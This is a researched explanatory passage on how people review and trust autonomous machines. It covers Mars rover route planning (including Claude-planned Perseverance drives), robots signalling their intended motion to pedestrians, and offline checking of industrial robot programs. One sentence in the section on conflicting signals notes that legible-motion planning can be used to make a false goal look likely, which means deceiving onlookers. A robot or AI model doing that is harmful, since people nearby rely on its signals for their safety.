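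Later rovers needed more checks. Curiosity, which landed in 2012, had tools that also showed drivers a plan's time and power use and its effect on temperatures, according to Tech Briefs. JPL's *Robot Sequencing and Visualization Platform (RSVP)* describes a simulator for Perseverance that runs the rover's flight software, so commands produce more realistic behaviour. JPL developed this and other new tools to meet a five-hour timeline for surface operations. Spirit and Opportunity had about ten drivers between them, while in late 2024 The Spokesman-Review reported two dozen for Perseverance alone.

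### Approving a plan that somebody has to defend

Besides driving, a rover takes pictures, drills rocks, warms its instruments and communicates with satellites, and all of this has to fit within its energy supply and a set of safety rules. Planners for Spirit and Opportunity arranged these activities with a program called MAPGEN (Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator). "Mixed-initiative" means that the person and the software both add to and change the plan.

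Scientists asked for more observations than a day could hold, so that no time or energy would go to waste. A member of the operations team called the Tactical Activity Planner then used MAPGEN to fit in as many as possible. The software enforced rules such as never moving the arm while driving. It also enforced constraints that scientists entered for particular observations. Suppose they wanted two readings of the sky at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart. If A and B are the times of the readings in minutes, the constraint is

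30 ≤ B − A ≤ 360.

With the earlier reading at 10:00, the later one had to fall between 10:30 and 16:00. If the planner tried to drag the later reading to 10:10, MAPGEN stopped it at 10:30. When a change forced other activities to move, the software kept them as close as it could to their previous times, which also meant the planner had fewer changes to check.

MAPGEN could build the whole plan by itself. These automatic plans included nearly as many observations as possible, but planners rarely used the feature. Planners had to explain every plan at a meeting of scientists and mission specialists, answer criticism and sign off on its validity. The automatic plans often had no structure that was easy to explain. They also ignored preferences that nobody had written into the software, such as which observations the scientists would least mind losing.

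Planners preferred to select a few requests, ask MAPGEN to fit them in, and look at the result before adding more. According to Bresina and colleagues, the resulting plan was similar to the automatic one, but planners could understand and adjust it as it grew. The approval meeting probably encouraged this, because planners faced questions from the people whose observations they had dropped and needed to know the reasons for each choice. If they had only had to click "approve", they could have accepted the automatic plan.

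MAPGEN was poor at giving those reasons. When it couldn't fit an activity in, it could list the constraints that conflicted with each other, but the list sometimes had hundreds of entries. Only the developers used these lists while building plans, to find bugs. Bresina and colleagues were working on ways to shorten the lists, which typically cut them to about a tenth of their length in examples from the mission. A planner might still have dozens of constraints to read before a deadline.

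This account comes from MAPGEN's developers, who report what planners preferred. The developers didn't compare how many errors planners found in automatic plans with how many they found in plans they had built step by step. The approval meeting may therefore have made plans easier to explain without making them safer.

### When the rover chooses its own path

Drivers can check a path in detail only where they have good pictures of the ground. Wagstaff (2009) notes that Spirit and Opportunity could travel farther in a day than people could observe and plan for the day before. To cover the extra distance, a rover has to assess some of the ground itself.

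Perseverance plans its own routes with software called AutoNav. As it drives, the rover takes pictures with pairs of cameras, builds a three-dimensional map of the ground ahead and looks for a safe route to the next goal. It considers about 1,700 candidate paths but checks only a handful in detail for clearance, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). It can detect hazards up to about 15 metres ahead, according to Landymore's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* (2025).

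This changes what people can approve before the drive.

| | Drivers choose the path | AutoNav chooses the path |
|---|---|---|
| What people approve | Each movement | Waypoints, limits and areas to avoid |
| What the simulation can show | The intended path | One path the rover might take |
| Who judges rocks along the way | Drivers, from pictures | Software, during the drive |
| When people learn the exact path | Before the drive | After the drive |

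Waypoints are fixed places on the route where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners usually put them no more than 100 metres apart. In Popular Science's *How Do You Drive a Car On Mars?* (2012), a Curiosity driver said that drivers also drew boundaries around regions they wanted the rover to avoid, and could tell it to stop if it met terrain outside a set range.

Verma (2026), in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, reports that after thousands of simulations the Perseverance team raised the rover's permitted tilt to 24 degrees and lowered the required clearance under its belly to 20 centimetres. Changes like these affect many later drives. If 24 degrees is too steep on loose ground, a reviewer who checks a plan against the limit won't find the problem.

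The rover needs to know where it is to stay out of areas marked as off limits. If its position estimate drifted by 2% of the distance travelled, it would be wrong by 8 metres after 400 metres, enough to cross a boundary drivers had drawn 5 metres from a sand trap. Perseverance can now correct its position estimate at the end of a drive by comparing pictures from the ground with orbital maps, without waiting for people on Earth. Engadget's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-world driving distance* describes a recent update that lets it do this check during a drive as well.

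People can also look for better pictures before they approve a route. NASA reported that in September 2021 the team used photographs from the Ingenuity helicopter to confirm that the rover could cross an area called Séítah. Perseverance then drove about 175 metres in a day towards the entrance, using the first 8 metres to build a map and choosing its own path for the other 167. The photographs were independent evidence about the route because the rover's own software had no part in collecting them.

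By 11 October 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, more than any other vehicle on another world. AutoNav accounts for more than 90% of that distance, according to Engadget. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* gives a comparable figure of about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity, and IEEE Spectrum gives about 6.2% for Curiosity.

IFLScience's *NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive on Mars* gives a more exact version of the 90% figure. By October 2024, the navigation software had evaluated the terrain for about 90% of the 32.1 kilometres driven. On open ground, the rover might have driven straight to the next waypoint, as a human planner would have told it to, so the figure doesn't show how often it left the route a person would have drawn.

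Sometimes the rover also drives on before anyone has compared the previous day's telemetry with the prediction. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* reports that Perseverance then held the records for the longest one-day drive, at 347.7 metres, and the longest drive without human review, at about 700 metres. Two days at the record one-day distance would cover only 695 metres, so the longer drive must have taken at least three Martian days.

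### Drives planned with Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Claude placed the waypoints, a task human planners normally do. AutoNav has the separate job of steering between waypoints.

According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used pictures from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars, and data on the slope of the ground to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rovers' programming language.

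JPL then ran the commands through its "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure, according to JPL, that the instructions were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic writes that the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards. Checking that many variables gives little assurance about the ground, because a simulation can track the current in every motor and still be wrong about whether a patch of sand will hold the wheels.

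Anthropic reports that the human planners made only minor changes. In its example, the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The drivers had pictures taken from the ground that Claude had not seen and that showed the ripples more clearly, and they split the route there more precisely than Claude had.

JPL's account differs slightly. It says the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, and its summary describes a route made "without the input of human route planners". Both accounts may be accurate if JPL was referring only to the orbital images and how the initial route was made. But Anthropic's description is more specific, and the company had no obvious reason to invent a correction to its own model's work. If Anthropic's description is right, the reviewers had independent evidence that the AI lacked, and they used it.

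Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. These two successes are weak evidence of reliability, because even if more than three in four such drives failed, two in a row would still succeed about once in 20 tries. AutoNav may also have contributed. JPL's animation of the 10 December drive shows the rover considering several paths as it went, so it could have steered round a rock that Claude had overlooked when planning the route.

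Engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve the time needed to plan a route, according to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic expects operators to use the time for more drives. However, a planner who lays out a route by hand studies the ground as she works, and if she receives a finished route instead, she has to make time for that study. MAPGEN's planners similarly struggled to explain plans they hadn't built. JPL could protect the review by reserving some of the saved hours for it. In October 2026, Verma wrote that the team was exploring whether generative AI could propose ways to guide AutoNav along a longer route, so the method was not yet routine.

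### Hazards the simulation didn't contain

Three of the best-known driving problems on Mars involved ground that looked safe in the pictures. *Physical-based simulation for Mars Exploration Rover tactical sequencing* describes a rehearsal tool for Spirit and Opportunity based on the rover's geometry and three-dimensional models of the terrain. Such a tool can show that the rover would tip over on a slope, but its main limitation is that it can't show that the surface would collapse unless someone supplies information about the soil's strength.

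In April 2005, Opportunity was crossing a plain covered with low ripples of windblown sand, much like others it had already crossed. On a planned drive of 90 metres, its wheels sank into a ripple about 30 centimetres high, which the team later named Purgatory. The rover was estimating its progress from the turning of its wheels, so it kept turning them for about 50 metres' worth of driving while barely moving, and dug itself in deeper. The team needed more than five weeks to free it.

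The plan depended on the wheels gripping this ripple as they had gripped the others. Opportunity could already detect such a mistake with visual odometry, which compares pictures taken before and after a movement to work out how far the rover has actually gone. *The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software* (Biesiadecki and Maimone, 2006) lists measuring actual motion among the tasks that drivers could hand over to the rover. But each measurement took minutes on the rover's slow computer, so drivers often skipped it on ground they considered easy.

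After Purgatory, drivers added regular slip checks. Slip is the share of the commanded distance that the rover fails to cover:

slip = 1 − (distance moved ÷ distance commanded)

If the wheels turn far enough for 5 metres and the rover moves only 2, the slip is 60%. The rover stops if the slip exceeds a limit the drivers have set. Checking every 5 metres means the rover can waste at most 5 metres of wheel turning before it detects the slip, instead of 50. The checks do not make the preview any better at identifying soft sand.

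By 2009, Spirit was driving backwards and dragging its broken right front wheel, as Wagstaff describes. That spring, its other wheels broke through a thin crust into loose sand. Cameras had photographed the crust, but a terrain model made from the pictures would have shown only the shape of the surface, not what lay beneath. Slip checks were of limited help because they detect a loss of grip only after it has begun, and Spirit had few working wheels with which to climb out. Engineers practised escape manoeuvres in a sandbox on Earth for months, but NASA gave up trying to free the rover in January 2010.

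What the engineers learned could not save Spirit, but later rovers are better protected against slipping. Perseverance's flight software now includes "dynamic slip tables", which model how much slip to expect. According to Verma, the team also drives across slopes to anchor the wheels on exposed bedrock. The tables should make predictions more accurate on ground the team already knows, such as steep slopes with loose soil. A model with no data about a hidden weak layer like the one under Spirit would still fail to predict its effect.

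In 2013, about a year after landing, Curiosity began to show holes and tears in its aluminium wheels, much sooner than engineers had expected. The thinnest parts of each wheel are less than a millimetre thick. Sharp rocks fixed in the ground did much of the damage because they didn't roll aside when a wheel pressed on them. A pointed stone a few centimetres high is too small to tip a rover or hit its belly, so a drive over it could pass the checks for balance and ground clearance.

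Drivers responded by choosing softer ground where they could and photographing the wheels regularly to track the damage. In 2017, JPL sent Curiosity new software that adjusts each wheel's speed to the terrain, which reduces how hard the other wheels push a wheel against a rock. Engineers also gave Perseverance thicker wheels with a different tread.

Curiosity's wheel damage was harder to catch in a daily review than a sand trap, because each drive added only a little. A reviewer could correctly judge each drive safe and still approve a hundred drives that together ruined a wheel. To find this kind of problem, engineers have to look at many drives at once or test hardware until it wears out. JPL is now running such tests for Perseverance's driving mechanisms and plans to reach the equivalent of 150 to 300 kilometres, project manager Steven Lee said in The Tribune's *NASA's Perseverance rover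 breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars*.

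## How do robots show people nearby where they are about to move?

A warehouse worker pushing a loaded cart towards a mobile robot has a few seconds to decide which side to pass on. Designers have tried to help people in this position predict the robot's next move by using the shape of the movement itself, light on the floor, lamps, speech, and augmented-reality headsets, which draw computer graphics over the wearer's view.

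### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an onlooker who knows the goal expects, and legible if it lets an onlooker who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. For example, a robot arm reaching for one of two cups can make its goal legible by swinging wide towards that cup. A straight line would be more predictable, but for much of the way the arm could just as well be reaching for the other cup.

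Their model assumes that an onlooker judges each possible goal by how efficient the movement so far would be as a way of reaching it. Efficiency needs a cost, such as the length of the path. If the robot started at S and has reached Q, the probability of goal G is

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp[−C(path so far) − V_G(Q) + V_G(S)] × P(G)

C is the cost of the path so far. V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the lowest cost of getting from the start to G. P(G) is the prior, or how likely the onlooker thought G was before the robot moved. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results for all the goals have to be scaled to add up to 1. With path length as the cost, the part in square brackets is minus the length of the detour the robot would be making if G were its goal. Goals that would make the movement look wasteful become less likely.

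Suppose a robot arm starts at (0,0) and is reaching for the cup at (1,4), with another cup at (−1,4). An onlooker initially thinks both cups are equally likely targets. Halfway along a straight path, at (0.5,2), the arm is 2.06 units from its target and 2.5 from the other cup. The onlooker now gives the target a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.44), or 61%, where 0.44 is the difference between the two distances. If the arm instead bends through (1.5,2), the distances at the bend are 2.06 and 3.20, and the probability is 76%. The bent path is 11% longer.

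A path's legibility is the average of this probability along the path, with more weight on early moments. The table uses an approximation based on three moments, weighted 3, 2 and 1.

| Distance reached towards the cups | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 54% | 61% |
| 2 of 4 | 61% | 76% |
| 3 of 4 | 73% | 81% |
| Weighted average | 59% | 69% |

The halfway figures would also fall, to 55% and 64%, if the whole layout were half as big, because the two detours would differ by less. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) explains that a robot reaching for something close could still switch to the other object with only a small detour, so it has to exaggerate its motion more to make its goal as clear as it would be over a longer reach.

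*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) applies this score to robots whose movements come from a trained generative model instead of a hand-written planner.

### How much exaggeration helps

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch slowed-down videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and right answers scored more the earlier they came. Legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The improvement is real but small, since the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

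Other participants rated how well each path matched what they had expected. The straight path scored highest for the dot and the person but not for HERB. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, they got five different answers. One person expected it to move one joint at a time, and another expected it to lean on the second object as a prop. The formula needs a single cost function that represents what onlookers expect, and for an unfamiliar machine there may not be one.

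The formula also puts no limit on exaggeration. In the example with two cups, an arm that swung out as far as (10,2) would travel nearly five times the straight distance, yet its position there would score 88% for clarity, higher than the modest bend. An onlooker would probably think the robot had broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient a path could be and showed 297 people seven versions of a movement, from straight to extreme. Scores rose up to a moderate limit and then stopped rising. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. They were more confident about the moderate version than about the straight or extreme one, and those who saw the extreme version were more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither object.

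Exaggeration can mislead when there are more than two objects. If there were a third cup at (3,4) in the example, the point where the arm bends, (1.5,2), would lie on the straight line to that cup. An onlooker at that moment would put the chance that the arm was heading for the third cup at 54%, and for the true one at only 35%. If the arm had gone straight, the true cup would have been the most likely target halfway, at 41%. Dragan and Srinivasa likewise found that when a goal lies between two others, the straight path is the most legible, because any exaggeration points to a neighbour.

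Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, tested how well people could guess which object a robot arm was reaching for. Forty people watched real arms reach for one of five objects in a row or one in a jumble of 20, and ranked their guesses after each part of the reach. The study compared an established planner for legible motion with a new one, which moves the arm as if the target attracted it and every other object pushed it away. The two did about equally well with five objects, but the new planner did significantly better with 20. Earlier planners had mostly been tested with two, three or seven objects, far fewer than a bin of parts in a factory holds.

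How much a robot should exaggerate its movements depends on the scene. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier learned system because it did not account for how ambiguous the surroundings were and needed an engineer to set the amount of exaggeration by hand.

Legible motion could also give a supervisor more time to stop an arm that is reaching for the wrong object. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports that earlier work had found legible motion can raise perceived safety, comfort and trust, but that researchers had barely explored how it affects the corrections people give. Higher trust might make a supervisor slower to intervene, as it did for the drivers in the test-track study at Volvo.

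### Which side, not which destination

When a robot comes towards you down a hallway, you need to know whether it will pass on your left or your right. It is obviously going to the other end, so it doesn't need to exaggerate its movement to show its destination, and two cups on a table are a poor model of this situation.

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, compared robot motion that reveals the robot's destination with motion that reveals which side it will pass on. In the study, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway, placing stickers on a pad at either end, while a wheeled robot approached them head-on. People walked more smoothly when the robot revealed its passing side, particularly when it kept updating its choice as they moved. They also found this robot more competent and less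 tiring to deal with.

A second study, again with 45 people, added a distraction. The formula used by Goyal and colleagues represents inattention by dividing the cost by a number λ. Doubling λ in the example with two cups lowers the onlooker's confidence at the bend from 76% to 64%, and with a very large λ every goal looks equally likely. Legible motion still helped the distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, so they did better than that limit suggests, but their ratings didn't consistently show the benefit.

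### Drawing the path on the floor

Before a robot moves, a projector can show its path on the floor that a person is about to cross. The robot's movement can reveal the plan only once the robot has started to carry it out.

Chadalavada (2016), in *Human Robot Interaction for Autonomous Systems in Industrial Environments*, studied an automated Linde forklift with an added LED projector. Chadalavada and colleagues found that, in realistic encounters, showing people the truck's trajectory and the area it was about to occupy was enough to improve their responses. The area matters because a forklift is much wider than the line it travels along, so a pedestrian can stand clear of the line and still be in the way.

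*Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) describes another experiment, by Watanabe and colleagues, in which walkers near a robot that projected its path didn't stop and moved towards the wall earlier. It also reports that people chose a safer alternative route when a forklift projected its plan. These results are better than a rise in comfort because the projection is meant to get people to move aside early. Yue, Tran and colleagues (2025) have applied the idea to automated vehicles that share an open space with pedestrians.

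A projected path also lets a person compare the robot's plan with the real floor. If the lit strip runs across her feet, she can see that the robot currently plans to move through the spot where she is standing. She can't tell whether it has detected her and planned for her to move or hasn't detected her at all, but stepping aside is the right response in either case.

Bright light washes out the projected image, and boxes or people standing in the beam block it, as *Mirror Skin* (2025) points out. Projection therefore works much better in a dim, clear aisle than in a sunlit loading bay full of pallets. It also needs extra hardware. *Communicating robot intentions* had to add a projector to a MiR100, a commercial mobile robot, before testing projection.

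### Seeing the path through a headset

Augmented-reality headsets avoid both problems because each wearer sees a separate picture. In *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018) tested several designs for showing where a flying robot, which has no face or body to signal with, was about to move. People did a task while the robot moved nearby. With several of the designs, they worked more efficiently than when they could see only which way the robot was facing.

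NavPoints, which marked points along the robot's route, worked best among the augmented reality designs, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*. Participants also liked it most. A plain arrow worked but gave less detail. A third design made the robot appear as a giant floating eyeball that looked where it was going. One participant said it showed the direction well but made them very nervous. Clear signals can be unpleasant, and drivers in Koo and colleagues' simulator similarly drove best with the messages they disliked.

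A headset can also show a robot that is hidden around a corner, where people can't see a light on the robot or a curve in its path meant to signal its direction. *Seeing Thru Walls* (Gu, 2021) had 18 people fetch objects from either side of a T-junction while a robot roamed the hallway. The headset drew the robot in its true position behind the wall, with an arrow for its planned direction. People felt safer and more efficient with the display, and the arrow helped beyond showing the robot alone.

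Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, came closest to testing whether a preview helps people catch a bad plan. They asked 32 people to judge whether planned movements of a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. A headset drew the planned movement over the real arm and blocks, and the comparison conditions were a flat screen and no display. Judgements with the headset were 16% more accurate than with the next best method and took 62% less time. Wearers could see the plan and the blocks together, and seeing the blocks directly gave them independent evidence for checking the plan.

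Accuracy combines the catch rate and the false rejection rate, so that result doesn't show which of them improved. The participants also knew to look for collisions, while a co-worker tightening bolts beside the arm is concentrating on the bolts. The engineer who programs the arm has time to check its movements in a simulation, but people walking past don't, and few of them will be wearing a headset.

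### Lights, words and body language

In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared several signals on the four-legged robot Spot. They showed 210 people online videos of Spot crossing a path, turning, passing someone or starting to move, and asked what it would do next.

| Signal | Correct guesses | 
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or bowing | about 44% |
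| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

People chose from six possible answers, and those who saw no signal did no better than chance. People did far better with text than with the other signals, but the test favoured text because the display read "TURNING LEFT" and one of the answers was "Turn Left". The researchers had also enlarged the display to make it easy to see. Text would have a smaller advantage in a noisy warehouse or for someone who can't read English. The researchers also hadn't optimised the robot's body movements for legibility, so the 44% result may understate how well movement can work as a signal.

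Two matching signals together didn't make people more accurate than one explicit signal. Body movement made people more accurate than no signal did, but slightly less confident (4.2 versus 4.7 on a seven-point scale). A pedestrian who guesses correctly but isn't sure may still hesitate.

Hetherington and colleagues found projected arrows more socially acceptable than flashing lights. Bautista and colleagues found that newcomers meeting a robot in a narrow hallway strongly preferred instructions such as "Please continue moving forwards" to statements such as "I will move out of the way". Experienced users preferred the statements, which were less intrusive. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) summarises both studies.

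When a robot says "I will move out of the way", it describes its plan, and a person can check the statement by watching whether the robot moves. "Please continue" tells the person what to do, which may be unsafe for reasons that have nothing to do with the robot, such as a forklift coming up behind it.

### What Amazon tried in its warehouses

*But Where Are You Going?!* (Fraune and Knepper, undated) brings together five small studies from Amazon's warehouses, where robots move carts among people who do the same job. Warehouse staff may work beside a robot for years, much longer than the hour that laboratory participants spend with one.

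The robots used simpler signals than those researchers have tested. One experimental model had beacon lights, and LED strips at the top and bottom that worked as turn signals. Proteus, a flat robot about a metre long that drives under carts and lifts them, had lights, sounds and eyes. It was still in early testing, and two people stayed near each unit to stop it if it did something unexpected.

These signals weren't self-explanatory. Some workers did not realise that the LED strips meant the same as a car's indicators, and one suggested adding "a real turn signal". With Proteus, each worker paid attention to whichever signals seemed most intuitive and felt uneasy about not knowing what the other signals meant. This drawback of adding channels doesn't appear in Cohen and colleagues' results, where people had been shown the signals in advance.

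Workers asked for blinkers, a light shining ahead of the robot, and a sign on its back showing its destination, such as the number of the chute it was taking the cart to. They wanted it to keep to one side of the aisle so that people would know which side to pass on. When some of them acted out the robot's role, they flashed imaginary blinkers or waved. Nobody suggested legible motion, but Fraune and Knepper don't take this as evidence against it. People rarely notice the small shifts they use to signal to each other on a pavement, so they would be unlikely to ask for them.

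People have little time to read a robot's signal before they pass it. Fraune or Knepper worked a shift moving carts and found that the passing side became clear at about 10 feet in the most cluttered places and up to 50 feet in open ones. If a worker and a robot each move toward the other at 1.3 metres per second, the brisk walking pace that workers suggested for distant robots, they close a 10-foot gap in 1.2 seconds and a 50-foot gap in about six. The worker would have time to read a destination sign only at the longer distance, but the sign might let them choose another aisle.

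Workers also saw signals in movements that weren't meant as signals. When a robot stopped abruptly for no visible reason, one participant took it as a sign of good braking and thought the robot could stop for a person. But the robots sometimes mistook reflections on the floor for objects, so the stop could equally have been a sensing error, and a robot with good brakes still won't stop for a person its sensors miss. These were small, qualitative studies in which one researcher sorted all the comments, and Amazon had not yet tested the suggestions on its robots.

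### Cars that signal to pedestrians

Pedestrians at a crossing often check whether the driver has seen them. For cars with no driver, designers have proposed using an external display instead, often called an eHMI (external human-machine interface), such as a text panel, a band of light, or an outward-facing speedometer.

*Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi, 2025) gave 153 people online a set of road-crossing scenarios with cars that could drive themselves anywhere. External displays helped participants understand what the car was about to do and made them feel safer and trust the car more. They ranked text and an outward-facing speedometer as more necessary than sounds.

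People can trust a car's external display when it is wrong. In *External human–machine interfaces can be misleading* (cited in *TransCAVE-E*, 2026), Kaleefathullah and colleagues had 60 people each make 50 crossings in a room with a simulated street projected around them. The display normally came on when the car was going to yield, but on two crossings it came on and the car kept going. The first time this happened, about a third of the participants walked into the road.

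The pedestrians could have seen that the car wasn't slowing down, but they had learned that the display was reliable and gave the car's movement too little weight, which is a form of automation bias. Many did use the display as an extra cue alongside speed and distance, as its defenders commonly say people always will. But a third of first encounters ended in a simulated collision, which is far too many when the real outcome would be getting hit by a car. People would probably be more careful on a real street than in a simulator, though years of correct signals would make them less careful.

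A car's signal also applies only to that car. On a street with two lanes in the same direction, a pedestrian who walks in front of a stopped car because its display invited her to may not see another car coming in the next lane until the last moment. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) examines streets of this kind in a virtual reality experiment with eye tracking. The outward-facing speedometer has an advantage here because it shows a fact that the pedestrian can compare with what she sees, and she is unlikely to mistake it for permission to cross.

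### When signals conflict or leave something out

In some of Cohen and colleagues' videos, the robot's text announced a right turn while its body turned left. Trust fell only slightly, though such a contradiction should make people wary, and confidence was no lower than with no signal at all. If people respond the same way in person, a robot with a faulty display could mislead them for some time before anyone complained. The viewers were in no danger, though, and someone who has to jump aside may judge the robot more harshly.

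A robot can also mislead people through movement alone. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, showed that the mathematics of legible motion can also be used to deceive, since a planner that can make the true goal look likely can do the same for a false one. In a warehouse, the more common worry is that a robot will mislead people by accident, for example by swinging out to the left, which clearly signals its plan, and then changing that plan.

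An accurate turn signal may not show whether a robot has noticed the people nearby. A robot with its left blinker on may correctly signal a turn but still endanger a worker on its left whom its sensors have missed. Amazon's workers seem to have understood this, because many of them asked for a separate sign that the robot had noticed them, either a beep, a movement of its eyes or a brief stop. Most groups in the acting sessions wanted the brief stop. Stopping takes longer than lighting a lamp, but a stopped robot is safe to walk past even if it stopped for the wrong reason.

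## How are industrial robot programs checked before they run?

A welding robot on a car line may repeat one program thousands of times, so engineers can justify spending hours checking it first. They do much of this in a simulated copy of the work cell, the fenced area that contains the robot, its tools and the fixtures holding the parts. Then they watch the real robot run the program slowly before letting it run at full speed.

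### From the office to the factory floor

In offline programming, an engineer who wants a robot to weld a bracket works on a computer with 3D models of the robot, the welding torch, the bracket and the clamps. She marks the seam, and the software generates the movements and animates them. *KiloBot* (2024), which presents a programming language for factory robots, describes the usual process, in which users inspect the movement in a simulator, verify it, and then download it to the real robot. The robot can keep working while she writes its next program, and she stays clear of the robot, as *Direct off-line robot programming via a common CAD package* (2013) points out.

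The software mainly checks whether the robot can reach each position and whether it will hit anything. To check reach, it calculates the joint angles that would put the torch at each position and tests whether the joints can turn that far. In the simplest case, an arm with two links of 0.8 and 0.6 metres can reach points between 0.2 and 1.4 metres from its base. To check for collisions, the software compares the shapes of the robot and its surroundings at closely spaced moments. If a torch moves at 2 metres per second and the software checks every 0.02 seconds, the torch travels 40 mm between checks and could pass through a thin pin undetected. Engineers can shorten the interval or add a safety margin around each shape.

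According to Bauer, Nowinski and colleagues (2026), in *Transmission Error Compensation for Industrial Robots Using Fourier Series*, robot programming still relies heavily on online teaching, an older method in which a person steers the real robot to each position and stores it. Even programs written offline commonly need adjusting this way, because the real arm doesn't go exactly where the simulated one does.

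For the slow run, engineers follow the safety standard ISO 10218, whose current edition has two parts (ISO, 2025). Part 2 requires cells to have a function that limits the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm per second, according to an excerpt published by the machine-safety company IBF Solutions. By default, this function must meet a reliability grade that allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Part 1 provides for a lockable mode selector, such as a key switch, and sets separate requirements for automatic running, manual running at reduced speed and manual running at high speed, according to the US standards body ANSI.

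The person in the cell usually holds an enabling switch, and the robot can move only while she keeps it pressed. Releasing it triggers a protective stop. She therefore has to consent throughout the movement as well as at the start. The standard lists the enabling function as conditional, so it isn't compulsory for every cell.

### Plan, look, execute

MoveIt, a free program that plans movements for robot arms, lets people preview each movement before the arm makes it. The user drags a virtual copy of the arm to a goal and presses "Plan". The software computes a path around the obstacles in its model. RViz, a 3D viewer, can then show the path as a looping animation or a trail of overlaid arms, according to the training course *Motion Planning using RViz*. The robot model turns red if the software detects a collision. Pressing "Execute" sends the path to the robot.

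In MoveIt's tutorial, a program can impose the same pause by drawing the tool's path and waiting for the user to press "Next". But the robot maker Hello Robot tells readers of its tutorial to click "Plan and Execute" if they don't want to review the simulated plan. It also tells them to make sure the robot is in an open space before they press "Execute", since the software can't avoid a chair that isn't in its model.

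A preview can also show a different plan from the one that runs. According to MoveIt's instructions, if a user moves the goal and does not press "Plan", the viewer may replay the path to the previous goal. The planner in Rosen, Whitney and colleagues' headset system makes random choices, so a user who rejects a path and asks for another is very unlikely to get the same one. With such a planner, someone who inspected a path and then clicked "Plan and Execute" instead of "Execute" would run a new path that nobody had inspected.

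By default, MoveIt limits speed and acceleration to 10% of the robot's maximum. This gives the user time to react, but it doesn't replace the reduced speed that ISO 10218 requires, because a tool that can move at 4 metres per second would still move at 400 mm per second, and the user can raise the limit in the same window.

### How far the real arm strays

A robot can be very repeatable and still inaccurate. The Stäubli arm that Bauer and colleagues tested returns to the same position to within 0.02 mm, but that position may be several millimetres from the programmed one. Gears have small manufacturing errors, joints give under load, and the sensors in standard robots measure the motor's angle instead of the arm's. Online teaching avoids the problem because the person stores positions that the real arm has already reached.

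| Robot or task | Mean error | Largest error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABB arm, reach 1.45 m | 0.97 mm | 2.16 mm | Bauer and colleagues, from earlier work |
| KUKA arm, reach 2.7 m | 4.26 mm | 5.75 mm | Bauer and colleagues, from earlier work |
| Stäubli arm, reach 0.515 m, error from one joint | 4.74 mm | 12.20 mm | Bauer and colleagues |

The Stäubli figures are estimates for an arm at full stretch. Bauer and colleagues measured how far the joint's angle was off and calculated the effect at the tool as

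error = 2 × reach × sin(angle error ÷ 2).

An average angular error of 0.0092 radians, about half a degree, produced an average position error of 4.74 mm. The researchers modelled the error and corrected the robot's commands, which cut the average to 0.79 mm. They also added the model to the simulation, where a shadow robot showed the expected deviation on top of the ideal robot. This makes the preview more realistic, but someone must first measure that particular arm with a laser tracker.

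Errors of this size can turn a simulated near miss into a real collision. If the software shows a 3 mm gap between the KUKA arm and a clamp, an average error in the wrong direction would close it. A 10 mm safety margin would cover the largest error measured on that arm, but not the error from a clamp bolted 20 mm from its position in the drawing.

*Offline robot programming assisted by task demonstration* (2024) reports similar gaps in finished programs that had passed validation in simulation. On the real stations, a welding robot strayed up to 2 mm from its path, and a robot applying adhesive to car glass strayed up to 4 mm. Possible causes included misalignment between the virtual and real cells, badly held parts, distortion, and the hardware. Angular errors in alignment displace parts more at greater distances. If the drawing shows a fixture half a degree off its true direction from the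 robot, a part 2 metres away will be 17 mm out of place.

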